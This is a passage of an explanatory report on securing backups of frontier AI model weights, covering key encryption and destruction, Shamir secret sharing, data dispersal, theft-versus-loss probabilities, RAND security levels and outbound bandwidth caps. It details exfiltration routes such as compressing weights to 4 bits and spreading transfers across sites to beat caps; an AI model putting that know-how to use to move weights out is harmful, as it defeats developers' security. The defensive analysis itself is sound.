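One solution is to encrypt each data key separately with two master keys, kept in distant regions, and store both encrypted copies with the checkpoint. This adds well under a kilobyte to the backup. The developer can also keep a spare master key on paper in a safe, since a 32-byte key can be written as 64 letters and digits. Either way, someone has to be able to find and use the spare key, so the team should sometimes run its restore test with it.

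### Deleting a model by destroying its key

Destroying every copy of a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, even files under a storage lock. In the earlier example, the lock kept a dangerous model in storage for two weeks after the developer had decided to destroy it. Destroying the key could have made the model unreadable much sooner.

When it sets up the backup, the developer has to plan how it could later make a locked checkpoint unreadable. If it stores each encrypted data key beside its checkpoint, as Google Cloud recommends, the lock will probably prevent the data key from being deleted too. The developer must then destroy the master key, which also makes every other backup that depends on that key unreadable. A separate master key for each training run would let the developer make one model's backups unreadable without affecting the others.

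Cloud key services usually wait, often for a week or more, before destroying a key, so that customers can reverse a mistake. The key may remain in the provider's backups for some time after that. The developer must also destroy any spare copies on paper, and may struggle to find them all if it made many to avoid losing the key.

Destroying the key also has no effect on readable copies of the weights, which may remain on the training cluster, on the machines that test the model, or at a site that once ran a full restore test. If a thief has already copied the key, destroying the developer's copies of it only stops the developer from reading the backup.

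An intruder can use the same method against the developer, because a compliance lock protects the encrypted checkpoints but not their master key. The power to destroy a key therefore needs at least as much protection as the power to delete the data.

### Thieves who store encrypted data

A thief who steals an encrypted checkpoint without the key can keep it in case the key leaks years later or someone finds a way to break the encryption. LastPass customers faced this problem because people choose passwords that others can guess. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a trillion machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. Google Cloud's instructions mention that a developer can generate a data key from a password, but a random number generator is much safer for a checkpoint.

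Quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, affect the two layers differently. The best known quantum attack on a cipher such as AES, Grover's algorithm, reduces the number of guesses to roughly its square root. For a 256-bit key, that still leaves about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, performed mostly in sequence, so cryptographers expect AES-256 to remain secure.

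Many systems protect the data key with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. This suits backups because the training site can create copies that it cannot read. But a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out the private key in the most common older systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A thief who had stored the checkpoint and its encrypted data key could then decrypt the data key and read the model without breaking AES.

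The developer can encrypt data keys with another AES key, as Google Cloud does throughout its own key hierarchy, instead of using a public-key method that a quantum computer might one day break. Network connections to the key service have traditionally used public-key methods too, to agree on a temporary key. Someone who recorded that traffic could later decrypt it and read the data key. NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant public-key encryption in 2024. A developer can combine one of these methods with an older one, so that a thief has to break both.

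The developer has to strengthen the encryption before a theft, since better encryption in 2030 won't protect a file stolen in 2026. How much harm a thief could do by decrypting the file years later depends on the model. Its commercial value will probably fall within a few years as better models appear, but if it can help someone build a weapon, it may stay dangerous for much longer.

### Splitting a key into shares

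Shamir notes that a key is most secure in a single, well-guarded location, but one accident there can destroy it. Storing copies in several places prevents that loss, but each copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key. A threshold scheme eases this tradeoff by dividing the key into n shares. Any k of them can rebuild the key, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

Ordinary locks can require several people to be present, but only with an impractical number of locks and keys. Shamir cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open and each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

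Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. To make any two of three shares enough to recover the key, the developer treats the key as a number and draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each share is one point on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share is not enough because many different lines pass through a single point.

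To make sure that a single point reveals nothing, the scheme uses only the remainders after division by a prime number. Suppose the key is 7, the random slope is 3 and the prime is 11:

share at position x = remainder of (7 + 3x) ÷ 11

| Site | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

Someone with the shares from sites 1 and 2 calculates the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 because remainders repeat every 11. Moving one step back along the line from site 1 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. Someone with only the share from site 1 knows just that the key plus the slope gives 10. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, for example, or 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all are equally likely. A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime, but the calculation is the same.

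A scheme that requires three shares uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. In general, a scheme that requires k shares uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Shamir recommends creating n = 2k − 1 shares in total. If two of three shares are needed to rebuild the key, the developer can lose one and still rebuild it, and a thief who steals one learns nothing about the key. If three of five are needed, the developer can lose two, and a thief who steals two still learns nothing.

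Requiring every share of a key is risky. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, lost his part, so the association had to annul the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association held a new election and changed the rule to require only two of the three parts.

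The developer can also replace the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new line through the key and giving each site a new share. In the example, a new slope of 6 gives shares of 2, 8 and 3. If a thief stole site 1's old share of 10 and later steals site 2's new share of 8, combining them gives the wrong key, 1. This works only if the sites destroy their old shares, so they shouldn't keep them in locked storage or on a tape that nobody will erase.

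Splitting the key into shares also helps with deletion. In a two-of-three scheme, destroying any two shares destroys the key, even if the third is forgotten in a safe. An intruder would likewise have to destroy two shares to make the backup unreadable.

The scheme doesn't protect the key once it has been rebuilt, so whoever controls the machine that combines the shares can copy it. Shamir describes a device that rebuilds the key for one task and then destroys it, and a hardware security module can do the same. The machine also needs a way to detect a damaged or false share, because the formula gives an answer for any two numbers. With GCM, decryption fails if the key is wrong, and the team can then try another pair of the three shares.

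### Splitting the checkpoint

The developer can divide the checkpoint in a similar way, so that no single site holds all of it. Shamir's method would work, but each share would be as large as the original. Three shares of the illustrative checkpoint would take up 42 TB. Rabin (1989), in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance*, offers a more compact method. It divides a file into n pieces, any k of which can rebuild it, and each piece is only 1/k the size of the file:

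total storage = (n ÷ k) × size of the file

If any two of three pieces are enough to rebuild the file, each site stores 7 TB, for a total of 21 TB. In a simple version, the first site stores one half of the file, the second stores the other half, and the third stores the sums of the corresponding numbers in the two halves. If the first number in one half is 20 and the first in the other is 50, the third site stores 70. If the first site burns down, the developer subtracts 50 from 70 and gets 20 back.

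Dispersal alone doesn't keep the weights secret, because in this version the first site holds half of them in readable form. The developer therefore encrypts the checkpoint with a fresh data key and disperses the encrypted file. It then splits the data key with Shamir's method and sends each site one share along with its piece of the file. The key shares are tiny and add almost nothing to the total size. Hugo Krawczyk published this combination in 1993 in *Secret Sharing Made Short*. A library on Hackage, an archive of Haskell software, draws on his work as well as Shamir's and Rabin's.

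| Method, for three sites | Storage at each site | Total | What a thief gets from one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 14 TB | 42 TB | The whole model |
| Shamir's shares of the checkpoint | 14 TB | 42 TB | Nothing |
| Dispersal without encryption | 7 TB | 21 TB | Part of the data, possibly readable |
| Encryption, dispersal and key shares | 7 TB | 21 TB | An unreadable piece and a useless key share |

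The training site has to send all 21 TB, which takes 35 minutes on a 100 Gb/s link, compared with 23 minutes for one full copy. A restore needs two sites that are working and connected, but each has to send only 7 TB.

A simpler alternative is to store the whole encrypted checkpoint at each site and split only the key. This takes up 42 TB, but the developer can recover the data from a single site and keep the key shares elsewhere. However, a thief who obtains the key can get the complete model by breaking into one storage site, instead of the two that dispersal requires. With dispersal, the fresh key for each checkpoint also prevents a thief from combining Monday's piece from one site with Tuesday's from another, although each site may hold several days' pieces.

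### Loss and theft with two of three shares

Suppose the illustrative developer has three backup sites. Each has a 2% chance of being destroyed during the run and a 0.5% chance of a theft, and these events are independent. If every site has a full copy that its staff can read, the developer loses the backup only if all three sites are destroyed, but a thief needs to succeed at only one:

- chance of loss = 0.02³ = 0.0008%
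- chance of theft = 1 − 0.995³ = 1.5%

With two-of-three shares, the developer loses the backup if at least two sites are destroyed, and a thief also needs at least two. There are three possible pairs of sites, plus the case in which all three are affected:

- chance of loss = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%
- chance of theft = 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ = 0.0075%

The shares make theft from the backup about 200 times less likely and loss of the backup about 150 times more likely. Both risks are still lower than with a single full copy, which has a 2% chance of loss and a 0.5% chance of theft.

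The training cluster still holds a full copy, whatever the developer does with its backups. The next table includes that copy and uses the same 2% and 0.5% figures.

| Backup | Storage for one checkpoint | Chance that the model is lost | Chance that someone steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 TB | 2% | 0.5% |
| One full copy | 14 TB | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Three full copies | 42 TB | 0.000016% | 2.0% |
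| Two-of-three shares | 21 TB | 0.0024% | 0.51% |
| Three-of-five shares | 23 TB | 0.00016% | 0.50% |

Splitting the key into shares can remove nearly all of the theft risk that the backup adds, but none of the 0.5% risk that existed before the backup. Going from two-of-three to three-of-five shares therefore makes little difference to the total theft risk. The additional chance of losing the model is also small, at 0.0024%. With an average of $500 million of training at stake, that is an expected loss of about $12,000.

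These figures depend heavily on thefts being independent. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that one intruder gets into all three backup sites, perhaps because they share an administrator or run the same faulty software. The chance of theft from three full copies would rise only from 1.5% to about 1.6%. With two-of-three shares, it would rise from 0.0075% to about 0.11%, or 14 times as much. The developer should therefore give each site its own administrators and passwords, and preferably a different storage provider.

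Someone must still be able to bring the shares together after a disaster, and a thief is most likely to get all of them by compromising that person or system. If a single engineer has the passwords for two sites, an attack like the one on LastPass would defeat the scheme. Each site can instead require its own staff to approve the release of a share, after confirming by phone that the request is real. This might add a few hours to a recovery, which matters little if the developer is still waiting for a second cluster.

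## How each added copy creates ways to steal the weights

Every additional copy passes through more hands, machines and buildings on its way to storage. Most people who handle an encrypted backup can't read it, but a few can.

RAND argued in a 2024 report on protecting weights that spare copies can undo a model's other defenses. For the report, it interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It looked for a real attack of each kind. When it found none, it kept the method on the list only if most of the experts who commented on it considered it likely or if several knew of secret cases.

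One of the routes is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". These include backups and researchers' working copies that the security team doesn't know about or protects less well than the main copy, and forgotten leftovers from training, such as old checkpoints. A thief who finds one can take it without getting past the defenses around the main copy.

RAND therefore advises developers to keep all copies on a few systems that they control and monitor closely. At SL2, the developer blocks the creation of stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and at most 20 people can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others called so small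 a number unnecessary or unworkable.

Because RAND left availability out of its study, it did not weigh this advice against the danger of losing the model. Its rules still leave room for an offsite backup, since they allow separate copies for training, research and production. But approving each copy is awkward when copies are made daily. The illustrative run would need 100 approvals, and an executive who has to approve a copy every day will soon stop checking the requests. The developer could instead approve the destination, schedule and number of copies once, and set an alarm for any copying outside those terms. The upload program then has standing permission to send the whole model offsite, so it needs better protection than almost any other program the developer runs.

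Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consider weights easier to protect than the know-how behind them. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is scattered across code, messages and people's memories. Storing copies of the weights at more sites gives up part of this advantage.

### Backups as a protection against theft

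RAND's later advice is more favorable to backups. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems of every kind. In the accompanying list of controls, RAND advises developers to back up model weights regularly and store them in secure locations (MW.BR-1). According to the list, this helps prevent "unauthorized access, theft, and replication of the model" and ensures recovery after a compromise.

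If an intruder tampers with the weights, the developer can replace them with a clean offsite backup. The backup is much less useful against theft, since a thief usually leaves the original in place. If the thief also deletes the original, perhaps to demand a ransom, the developer can restore it from the backup, but the thief still has the stolen copy. Storing the backup in a secure location limits the risk that the backup adds, but does not make the training site more secure.

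Backups could reduce theft because researchers who trust the official backup have less reason to keep private copies on machines that nobody monitors. This is plausible, but the list doesn't mention it, and it works only if the developer also finds and deletes the private copies.

### One copy from upload to disposal

Suppose the illustrative developer makes an offsite copy on day 40. It encrypts the checkpoint before sending it to a storage provider, and a second team writes the encrypted files to tape for a vault.

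| Stage | Who could take the copy | Can they read it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup software | Its maker, or someone who tampers with an update | Yes, if it runs before encryption |
| Upload service | Its operators, or someone with their credentials | Yes, before encryption |
| Network | The carrier's staff, or someone tapping the line | No |
| Storage provider | Its administrators, or someone with the account password | No |
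| Vault | Guards and technicians | No |
| Transport | The courier, or a cargo thief | No |
| Restore test | The test team and the cluster's administrators | Yes |
| Disposal | Recyclers, and buyers of used disks | Only if someone stored readable files on the disk |

The table assumes that a thief cannot get the key at any stage marked "no". Without encryption, every answer would be "yes".

Backup software can read everything it backs up, and the developer may not have written it. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. According to RAND, the attack affected Microsoft, Intel and several US government departments. To limit this risk, a developer can encrypt the checkpoint with its own program, small enough to inspect line by line, and give commercial backup software only the encrypted files.

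The upload service's credentials need narrow limits, because a mistake with them can expose far more than one file. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data through an access token that covered more than they intended. The data, equal in size to 2.7 full checkpoints of the illustrative run, included backups of employees' computers, with passwords and keys. Guards and alarms would not have helped, because nobody broke in. The upload service should run on a dedicated machine that can connect only to approved addresses.

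The network carrier sees only encrypted data, though it can tell when the developer sends a checkpoint and roughly how large it is. Much the same is true of the storage provider, as long as it doesn't have the key. Under RAND's benchmark for SL3, no outside service may have access to the weights, so a developer that uses a cloud provider must encrypt the files before uploading them and keep the key. A copy can also simply be less well protected than the original. Uber kept backups of databases with user data in a software development environment that it protected less well than its live systems, and attackers got in there.

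RAND warns that encryption alone isn't enough against someone who can touch a machine, because they can plant a device that records the key the next time an authorized person uses it. This danger is serious on a training cluster but much smaller in a vault where nobody ever enters a key. Keeping it small requires that vault staff never decrypt a copy, even to check that it works. Guards still matter because break-ins happen. RAND cites a Chicago data center where robbers overpowered the guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years.

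A tape is most exposed in transit. In 2011, a thief took backup tapes with the records of about 4.9 million military patients from a contractor's parked car in Texas. Cargo thieves also target AI hardware. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NBC report that thefts in transit have cost the industry more than $100 million since June 2026. In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a data center campus in Georgia, and $13 million of equipment disappeared. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared in a similar way after someone also interfered with its GPS tracker.

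These thefts don't seem to have involved any data. The shipments were on their way to construction sites, and new servers have no checkpoints on them. The thieves probably wanted hardware to resell, so a tape cartridge that costs less than $300 would hardly interest them. But the cases show that an escort and a tracker may not stop an organized group that knows the route. The courier should therefore carry only encrypted tapes, and the key should never travel with them.

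A restore test produces readable weights at another site, if only briefly. The greater danger may come afterward, if temporary files remain on the test cluster. One remedy is to encrypt the cluster's disks with a key made for the test and destroy that key at the end. Without such a routine, people leave copies wherever is convenient. In 2006, a thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million veterans and military personnel. Investigators recovered the laptop with the data intact, but this alone didn't rule out copying, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

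Disposing of old disks is the last stage, and the easiest to neglect. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the brokerage arm of the bank Morgan Stanley $35 million for failing to protect the data of about 15 million customers. To get rid of old equipment, the firm had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data, and some of the drives were later sold in an online auction with customer data still on them. If a disk breaks, the developer can't overwrite it, but a specialist may still be able to read it. This doesn't matter much if the disk has only ever held encrypted files. Otherwise, staff should shred it on the premises instead of returning it to the manufacturer for a refund.

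### How little a thief has to take

The developer needs the whole 14-terabyte checkpoint to resume training smoothly. A thief who wants to use the model needs only the weights, which take up 2 TB at 16 bits each. Storing each weight in 4 bits reduces that to 0.5 TB:

1 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 0.5 trillion bytes

The rounding makes the model somewhat worse, but RAND notes that 4-bit models still perform decently. It advises developers to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit version. It also says that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts. The transfer times below assume, as before, that 80% of the link is usable.

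| What the thief takes | Size | 1 Gb/s link | 10 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 39 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 0.125 TB | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |

An alarm that goes off when 14 TB leaves the building would miss the last three versions, and an outbound limit based on the size of a full checkpoint would not stop them. The 4-bit version also fits on a USB stick, so a developer could lose a trillion-parameter model by dropping one in the street. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted stick in a London street. It contained details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen.

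The optimizer state still has some value to a thief, who could use it to continue training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model, and the settings stored in a full checkpoint would probably reveal more. A rival laboratory might therefore want all 14 TB, unlike a criminal who only wants to run the model.

Encryption removes much of the thief's advantage, because someone who can't read the files can't shrink the weights by rounding them to 4 bits. They have to take complete encrypted pieces and find the key as well. They could still skip the optimizer files if the file names identified them, but the developer can prevent this by giving all pieces the same size and meaningless names. Leaving out the redundant 16-bit weights also helps a little, because the smallest complete set of weights in the backup is then the 32-bit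 one, at 4 TB.

### Known thefts of frontier models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a frontier developer's systems or backups and stealing a leading model's weights. The two leaks that RAND counts happened differently. Meta gave its 2023 language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted it online. The Mistral model was leaked by an employee of a customer with early access, according to the company, and a copy already compressed to fewer bits per weight was enough to leak it. Neither copy was a backup, but each came from a copy that the developer had given to someone else.

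Much of what officials and journalists call the theft of AI models is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "theft via distillation". Distillation requires only access to the model's answers, so keeping more backups does not increase the risk of it.

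The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one may have good reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they know of. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go undetected for years.

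One way to detect a theft is to place a decoy, such as a fake set of weights that nobody has a reason to open, and raise an alarm if someone opens it. Decoys would suit a backup vault, where people rarely read anything. RAND includes them in its benchmark for SL3 but adds that many experts think they don't work.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, is not reassured by the companies' promises. Nevo writes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo also argues that companies would suffer only a fraction of the harm if someone compromised their systems. A developer gets nearly all the benefit of an extra backup copy, while other people bear part of the risk, so even a developer that calculates carefully may keep more copies than the public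 would want.

### The comparison with deployed models

A developer might argue that storing one more encrypted copy in a vault adds little risk, because thieves have easier targets. A popular model already runs on thousands of servers in many data centers, and all of those servers need readable weights.

How much risk an extra copy adds depends on how thieves choose their targets. Suppose a released model runs in ten data centers, each with the same 0.5% chance of a theft as the training site in the illustrative run. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. An eleventh readable copy raises it to 5.4%. For an unreleased model held only at the training site, a second readable copy raises the chance from 0.5% to 1.0%. The extra copy increases the risk by about a tenth in the first case and doubles it in the second, but both increases are about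 half a percentage point. Already having ten copies is therefore not a good reason to add an eleventh that anyone at the site can read.

The developer's reply is stronger if a thief can make only one serious attempt and picks the easiest target. An extra copy then matters only if it is easier to steal than the others, and a well-guarded backup of a widely deployed model probably isn't. Encryption strengthens the reply even more. If the thief needs both the file and the key, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being stolen, the backup adds only a 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, chance of theft.

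It is hard to say how exposed the deployed copies are. Anthropic's models also run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued there that executives at these companies could gain access to the machines holding the weights, although Anthropic's security policy promised protection against corporate spies. Anthropic staff answered that the company applies the same protections in its partners' data centers. They also said that the policy doesn't cover people with access to systems that process the weights, and one of them thought this exception could include partners' employees.

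Habryka estimated that such a reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies were authorized to access the weights, and thought that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it difficult to get the weights out. Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. Nobody outside the companies can settle the dispute, but the number of a storage provider's employees who can reach a backup doesn't matter much if the provider never has the key.

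The comparison with deployed copies doesn't apply to unreleased models, including any model still in training. Few systems hold such a model's weights, so the backup may well be the easiest copy to steal. A rival can pay for access to a released model and distill its abilities, but it can't query a model that is still in training, so it would have to steal a copy.

Even a released model may be easier to steal from a readable backup, which exists to be copied in full, than from a server that only needs to send out text. The number of copies is therefore a rough guide to the risk at best, because one file that an engineer can download may be more dangerous than a thousand servers that only return answers.

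### Models kept for years

Developers can delete the backups of a training run soon after it ends, but some want to keep finished models much longer. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses extensively within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring an old model back, and researchers may want to study one long after customers have stopped using it.

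While a model is in service, its archived copy is one of many. After the developer retires the model and clears the servers, the archive may hold the only remaining copies, in which case a thief would have to steal the weights from there. If the developer used the model only internally, few other copies may ever have existed.

The risk of theft also grows the longer a copy is kept. If a readable copy has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in each 100-day period, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.995³⁶·⁵, or about 17%. The archive will probably outlast the staff who set it up, the disks it started on and the software that reads it, and each time it moves to new disks, someone has to destroy the old ones.

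Encryption protects an archive less well than it protects a short-lived backup, because a thief can steal the file and the key years apart. For example, a thief could take the encrypted file in the second year and the key in the ninth. If each has a 17% chance of being stolen within the decade, the chance that a thief gets both is about 0.17 × 0.17, or 3%. That is more than a thousand times the 0.0025% chance for the training run.

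The developer can reduce this risk by re-encrypting the archive every year with a new key and destroying the old key and the old files. A thief then has to steal the file and its key within the same year. The chance of each theft is about 1.8% a year, so the chance of both is about 0.03% a year, or 0.3% over the decade. The developer needs storage that allows deletion once a year, so it can't lock the files for the whole ten years.

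An archive is easier to protect in some ways. It needs only the weights, and nobody is in a hurry to read them, so the developer can keep the files offline, divide the key among several people and accept a restore that takes a week. Fewer thieves will want an old model, unless it could help someone do serious harm. A developer that promises to keep the weights of such a model indefinitely must also guard them for as long.

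### Administrators and software shared between sites

The low figure for an encrypted backup holds only if stealing the file doesn't make it easier to steal the key. Suppose a quarter of the intruders who get into the storage site can also get the key, perhaps because the same administrator manages both. The chance of a successful theft during the run is then 0.005 × 0.25, or 0.125%, which is 50 times the low figure. The LastPass thief needed access to only one engineer's vault to get from the first theft to the backups.

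Sites that look separate may depend on the same companies. A developer could store the file with one cloud provider and the key with another, while its staff log in to both through Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. In 2022, intruders who got into Okta through one of its contractors reached 366 of its customers, according to RAND. The next year, attackers used one stolen Microsoft key to forge logins for the email accounts of dozens of organizations. Separate passwords for the two sites would have offered little protection in either case if both sites relied on the compromised service.

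The connection can also be something nobody thinks of as part of the security system. Attackers who stole data on 110 million customers of the US retailer Target got into its network through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. Two vaults on different continents might likewise share a brand of alarm, server firmware or a maintenance company. Experts also told RAND that some people, such as those in legal departments, may have emergency access to all the keys that protect a company's secrets. RAND's researchers were particularly concerned about this route, partly because some of these departments know little about technology.

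The developer can list every person and product that can log in to a site, enter it or update its software, and check what else each can reach. If the same person or product can reach both the file and the key, the developer's calculation has missed a way to steal the model. The developer can then use a different person or product for one of the two, or require a second person from another team to approve any use of the key.

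Giving each backup site its own administrators increases the number of people with access. If three sites each need four administrators, twelve people have access instead of the four who would if the sites shared staff. If every site has a readable copy, any of the twelve could steal the model alone, so insider theft becomes more likely. If each site has only a piece of the encrypted checkpoint and one share of the key, none of them can read the model without help from another site. A developer should therefore encrypt and divide its backups before it hires more people to look after them.

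## Sending copies out when outbound data is limited

A thief who gets into a training cluster still has to get the weights out, and a large model's weights are a very large file. A developer can slow the theft with an outbound limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the cap is low enough, the theft takes weeks, and the security team has that long to notice it. The cap also slows the developer's own backups. With a cap low enough to delay a thief by a month, a full checkpoint of the illustrative run would take longer to send than the run lasts.

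### Why a slow exit protects weights

Ryan Greenblatt made an early case for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). Most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, are small enough to send out of a building in seconds. Model weights may be much easier to secure because they are too large to send that quickly.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. Most security measures work only against attacks that someone anticipated, but a cap on outbound data works even if nobody knows how the intruder got in.

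The developer can work out the cap from the delay it wants:

cap in bits per second = 8 × bytes worth stealing ÷ seconds of delay

Capping the cluster's total outbound data at about 6.2 megabits per second (Mb/s), or 67 GB a day, would make stealing the illustrative model's 2 TB of 16-bit weights take 30 days. That cap is slower than many home internet connections, yet the 4-bit version of the weights, at 0.5 TB, could still be stolen in about a week. Making that theft take 30 days would require a cap of about 1.5 Mb/s, or 17 GB a day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that compression can shorten a theft by several orders of magnitude.

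Slowing a theft helps only if someone is watching for it. If the security team has a 10% chance of noticing a theft each day it continues, the chance of catching a 30-day theft before it ends is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The chance of catching a one-hour theft is less than 0.5%.

Caps are hardest to apply where a model serves customers. If a popular model generates 100 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, its data centers have to send out 400 GB of text a day, 24 times what the lower cap allows. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, which shrinks much more than weights do, and setting the strictest limits for the most capable models. A training cluster serves no customers and sends out little except logs and measurements, so it could operate under a very low cap if it didn't also have to send backups.

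### What the laboratories have said

Anthropic announced limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The more than 100 security measures included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outbound traffic). Anthropic said the limits had already forced it to find out how data leaves its systems. It expected to lower them over time until stealing weights unnoticed became very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low.

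The accompanying report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the limits on outbound data "a more unique, experimental control" and says that weights may eventually have to stay on networks with no outside connection. The measures as a whole were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights.

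Anthropic later made more modest claims about what the limits achieve. Its February 2026 Risk Report said that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The report also lists a rule that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Under such a rule, an offsite cloud backup must also be inside the perimeter, with the same controls as the original.

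Outbound limits were still among ten main measures in the next report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of it. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have known gaps.

At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Unlike an outbound limit, which controls how fast data leaves, a default block controls where data can go, so a cluster can send out a backup only through an explicit exception. In 2025, Anthropic had listed reducing exceptions to its controls as one of its next steps. It has not publicly explained how backups get past these controls or how low its outbound limits are.

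Anthropic has also become more optimistic about isolated networks. In May 2026, it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the trial was to include "green lines", which are limited remote connections into an isolated network. A system that only runs a finished model is easier to isolate than a training cluster, because the weights must be copied in but never need to be copied out.

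Less is public about other laboratories. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI protects its weights by keeping internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access. The report dates from July 2025 and relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

### Why one cap cannot serve both purposes

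Sending the illustrative run's 14 TB checkpoint once a day requires an average of 1.3 gigabits per second (Gb/s). That is 210 times the outbound cap that delays theft of the 16-bit weights by 30 days, and 840 times the corresponding cap for the 4-bit weights. The table's last column assumes the same 10% daily chance of noticing a theft.

| Outbound cap | Time to send a 14 TB checkpoint | Time to steal 2 TB | Time to steal 0.5 TB | Chance of noticing the 0.5 TB theft in time |
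|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Mb/s | 840 days | 120 days | 30 days | 96% |
| 6.2 Mb/s | 210 days | 30 days | 7.5 days | 55% |
| 185 Mb/s | 7 days | 1 day | 6 hours | 3% |
| 1.3 Gb/s | 1 day | 3.4 hours | 51 minutes | 0.4% |

Less frequent backups don't solve the problem. If the cap is just high enough for the developer's own copies, its speed cancels out:

time to steal the model = interval between copies × size of the stolen version ÷ size of the copy

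The 4-bit weights are one twenty-eighth the size of a full checkpoint, so a thief could send them out in one twenty-eighth of the interval between copies. With weekly copies, that is six hours. Copying only the 16-bit weights offsite raises the fraction to one quarter, but making the theft take 30 days would still limit the site to one copy every 120 days, which is longer than the 100-day run.

Extra readable copies also weaken the caps, because the sites' limits add up. If three sites each have a cap of 1.5 Mb/s, an intruder with access to all of them could take a third of the 4-bit weights from each and finish in 10 days instead of 30. The developer therefore has to divide one total limit among all the places where someone could read the weights.

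### The draft standard for SL5

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires every system with direct access to the most sensitive models to be in a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building. A developer may have several enclaves in different places, but they "may not be directly connected via network". Hardware enforces a strict cap on the data leaving each enclave, so the cap holds even if an intruder controls the software. Any transfer too large for the cap must travel by road or air on encrypted physical media, such as tapes or disks.

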